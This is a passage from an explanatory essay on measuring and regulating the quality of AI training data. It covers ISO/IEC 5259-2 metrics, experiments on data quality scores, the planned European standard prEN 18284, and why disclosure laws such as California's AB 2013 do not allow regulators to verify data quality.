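Technical standards could fill in the details. The main international one is ISO/IEC 5259-2. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 characteristics, including accuracy, balance, diversity and representativeness. The draft defines "target population" much as statisticians do. It defines "fidelity" only for models and simulations, and fidelity is not one of the 23 characteristics. Each organisation selects the characteristics and measures it needs and sets its own acceptance criteria, which can be quantitative or qualitative. ISO/IEC's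 *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the European edition.

Most of the measures are ratios, and the difficulty is in deciding what to count. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of syntactic accuracy, the share of values that are syntactically accurate. The standard has no procedure for deciding which values qualify, so two developers can follow it and get different scores from the same file.

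Jung and colleagues, three of whom also worked on METRIC, sorted the measures in this standard and an older one, ISO/IEC 25024, by what a developer needs to compute them. Some measures, such as the share of empty fields, need only the data. Others need settings, such as the valid range for a temperature, which an expert can supply or a program can learn from a clean reference dataset. A third group, which includes the representativeness ratio, needs expert judgement each time and so cannot be automated.

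Representativeness can still be checked. *Data Quality Assessment* (2024) points out that comparing a dataset with its reference population often requires only summary statistics for that population, not individual records. For example, a published table of patients' ages would be enough to check a dataset's age distribution. But an expert has to choose the population and decide which characteristics matter.

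Jung and colleagues turned 20 of the measures into software and tested 15 on a table of 1,000 hospital records. They fitted the software's settings to four fifths of the table, then scored the remaining fifth after damaging it in six ways. Syntactic accuracy fell by 0.49 when half the values in a column had typing errors, but by only 0.004 when half were swapped with others from the same column, because every swapped value had already appeared in the data used for fitting. But a measure that checks whether related columns agree fell by 0.89. At least four measures reacted to each kind of damage, which is a good argument for using several together.

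The test also shows why one pass mark would not work for every measure. On the undamaged table, average scores ranged from 0.037 to 1. The lowest was for a uniqueness measure, which makes sense for patient numbers but not for a column of hospital types. Typing errors raised this score because they create values that appear only once.

A second experiment used a synthetic table of 745,380 patient records for predicting falls. The team trained a model on clean records and damaged only the test records. As the share of damaged values rose to half, several quality scores fell, and the model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.78. This is evidence that the scores can indicate bad data going into a trained model, but the experiment did not test whether they predict how well a model will learn from a damaged training set.

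A European standard in preparation will define metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of AI datasets, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives a start date of 5 September 2024 and lists prEN 18284 as the planned number. The standard could have legal weight if the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Products that follow a cited standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains for a related standard.

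| Document | What it offers for measuring data | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Metric Hub | 60 metrics, with no thresholds | The developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Requirements in words, with no metrics or thresholds | The developer at first, then whoever enforces the Act |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Measures, mostly ratios | The organisation, through its own acceptance criteria |
| prEN 18284 | Planned metrics and methods | Unclear, since the published scope mentions no minimum values |

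### Why disclosure is not verification

If developers choose their own measures and limits, regulators need a way to check the result. Several laws rely on disclosure. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and approximate size. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such disclosures do not let anyone verify the data's quality.

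A description of a dataset can tell an auditor which sources the developer used and how the developer cleaned the data. To judge how representative the data are, the auditor needs the whole dataset or a large enough random sample, and disclosure rules do not require developers to provide either. For example, a developer could truthfully report two million X-rays from forty hospitals even if 95% of them came from one hospital.

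Auditors cannot easily recover the missing information from the finished model either. A model may never reproduce a document it was trained on, and its answers don't show whether the people in the data consented.

Shen, Liu and colleagues also warn that AI disclosures may be hard to verify, citing American food labels, which inspired many proposals for such disclosures. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in random checks in 1994 that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped verifying labels by random sampling. Both agencies had plenty of scientists, whereas most regulators have few AI experts, and AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to a particular agency.

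The argument is convincing for published summaries, but regulators can have other powers. As adopted in 2024, Article 74 of the AI Act gave the authorities that supervise products a right to access the datasets behind high-risk systems where their work requires it. Access would solve the problem of the forty hospitals, but an inspector still could not tell which patients never reached any of them.

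### The case for recording how the data came about

Much of what an inspector needs to know concerns how people produced the data. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined what experts could verify under two checklists for government purchases of AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. It concluded that experts could already measure many properties of data but often could not say what the results implied. For instance, if annotators disagree about some share of traffic images, nobody knows how much less safe that makes a car trained on them. Good documentation, in contrast, helps both experts and the public investigate.

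They also describe a fault that no calculation on the records alone would reveal. Some healthcare algorithms predicted patients' medical costs without bias, but their users treated cost as a measure of how ill patients were. Minority patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally ill patients from other groups. Even if every cost figure was correct, using cost to measure illness made minority patients seem healthier than they were.

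Article 10 is more specific about this kind of record than about statistics. Developers must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and must state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. They must also look for gaps and plan how to address them. In the made-up park, a log of patrol routes would show that the rangers had rarely gone far from their posts, so a record of "no poaching" often meant that nobody had looked. For the chest X-rays, a note on whether each patient had already been treated would have pointed to the problem with the chest drains.

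Documentation is also easy to do badly. Shen, Liu and colleagues expect some developers to list thousands of sources without saying which ones matter, or to write only "publicly available online content". The most useful entries are specific enough for an outsider to check, such as the dates and places of collection, how many people declined to take part, and how many annotators labelled each item. An inspector with access to the data can then compare a random sample with the description.
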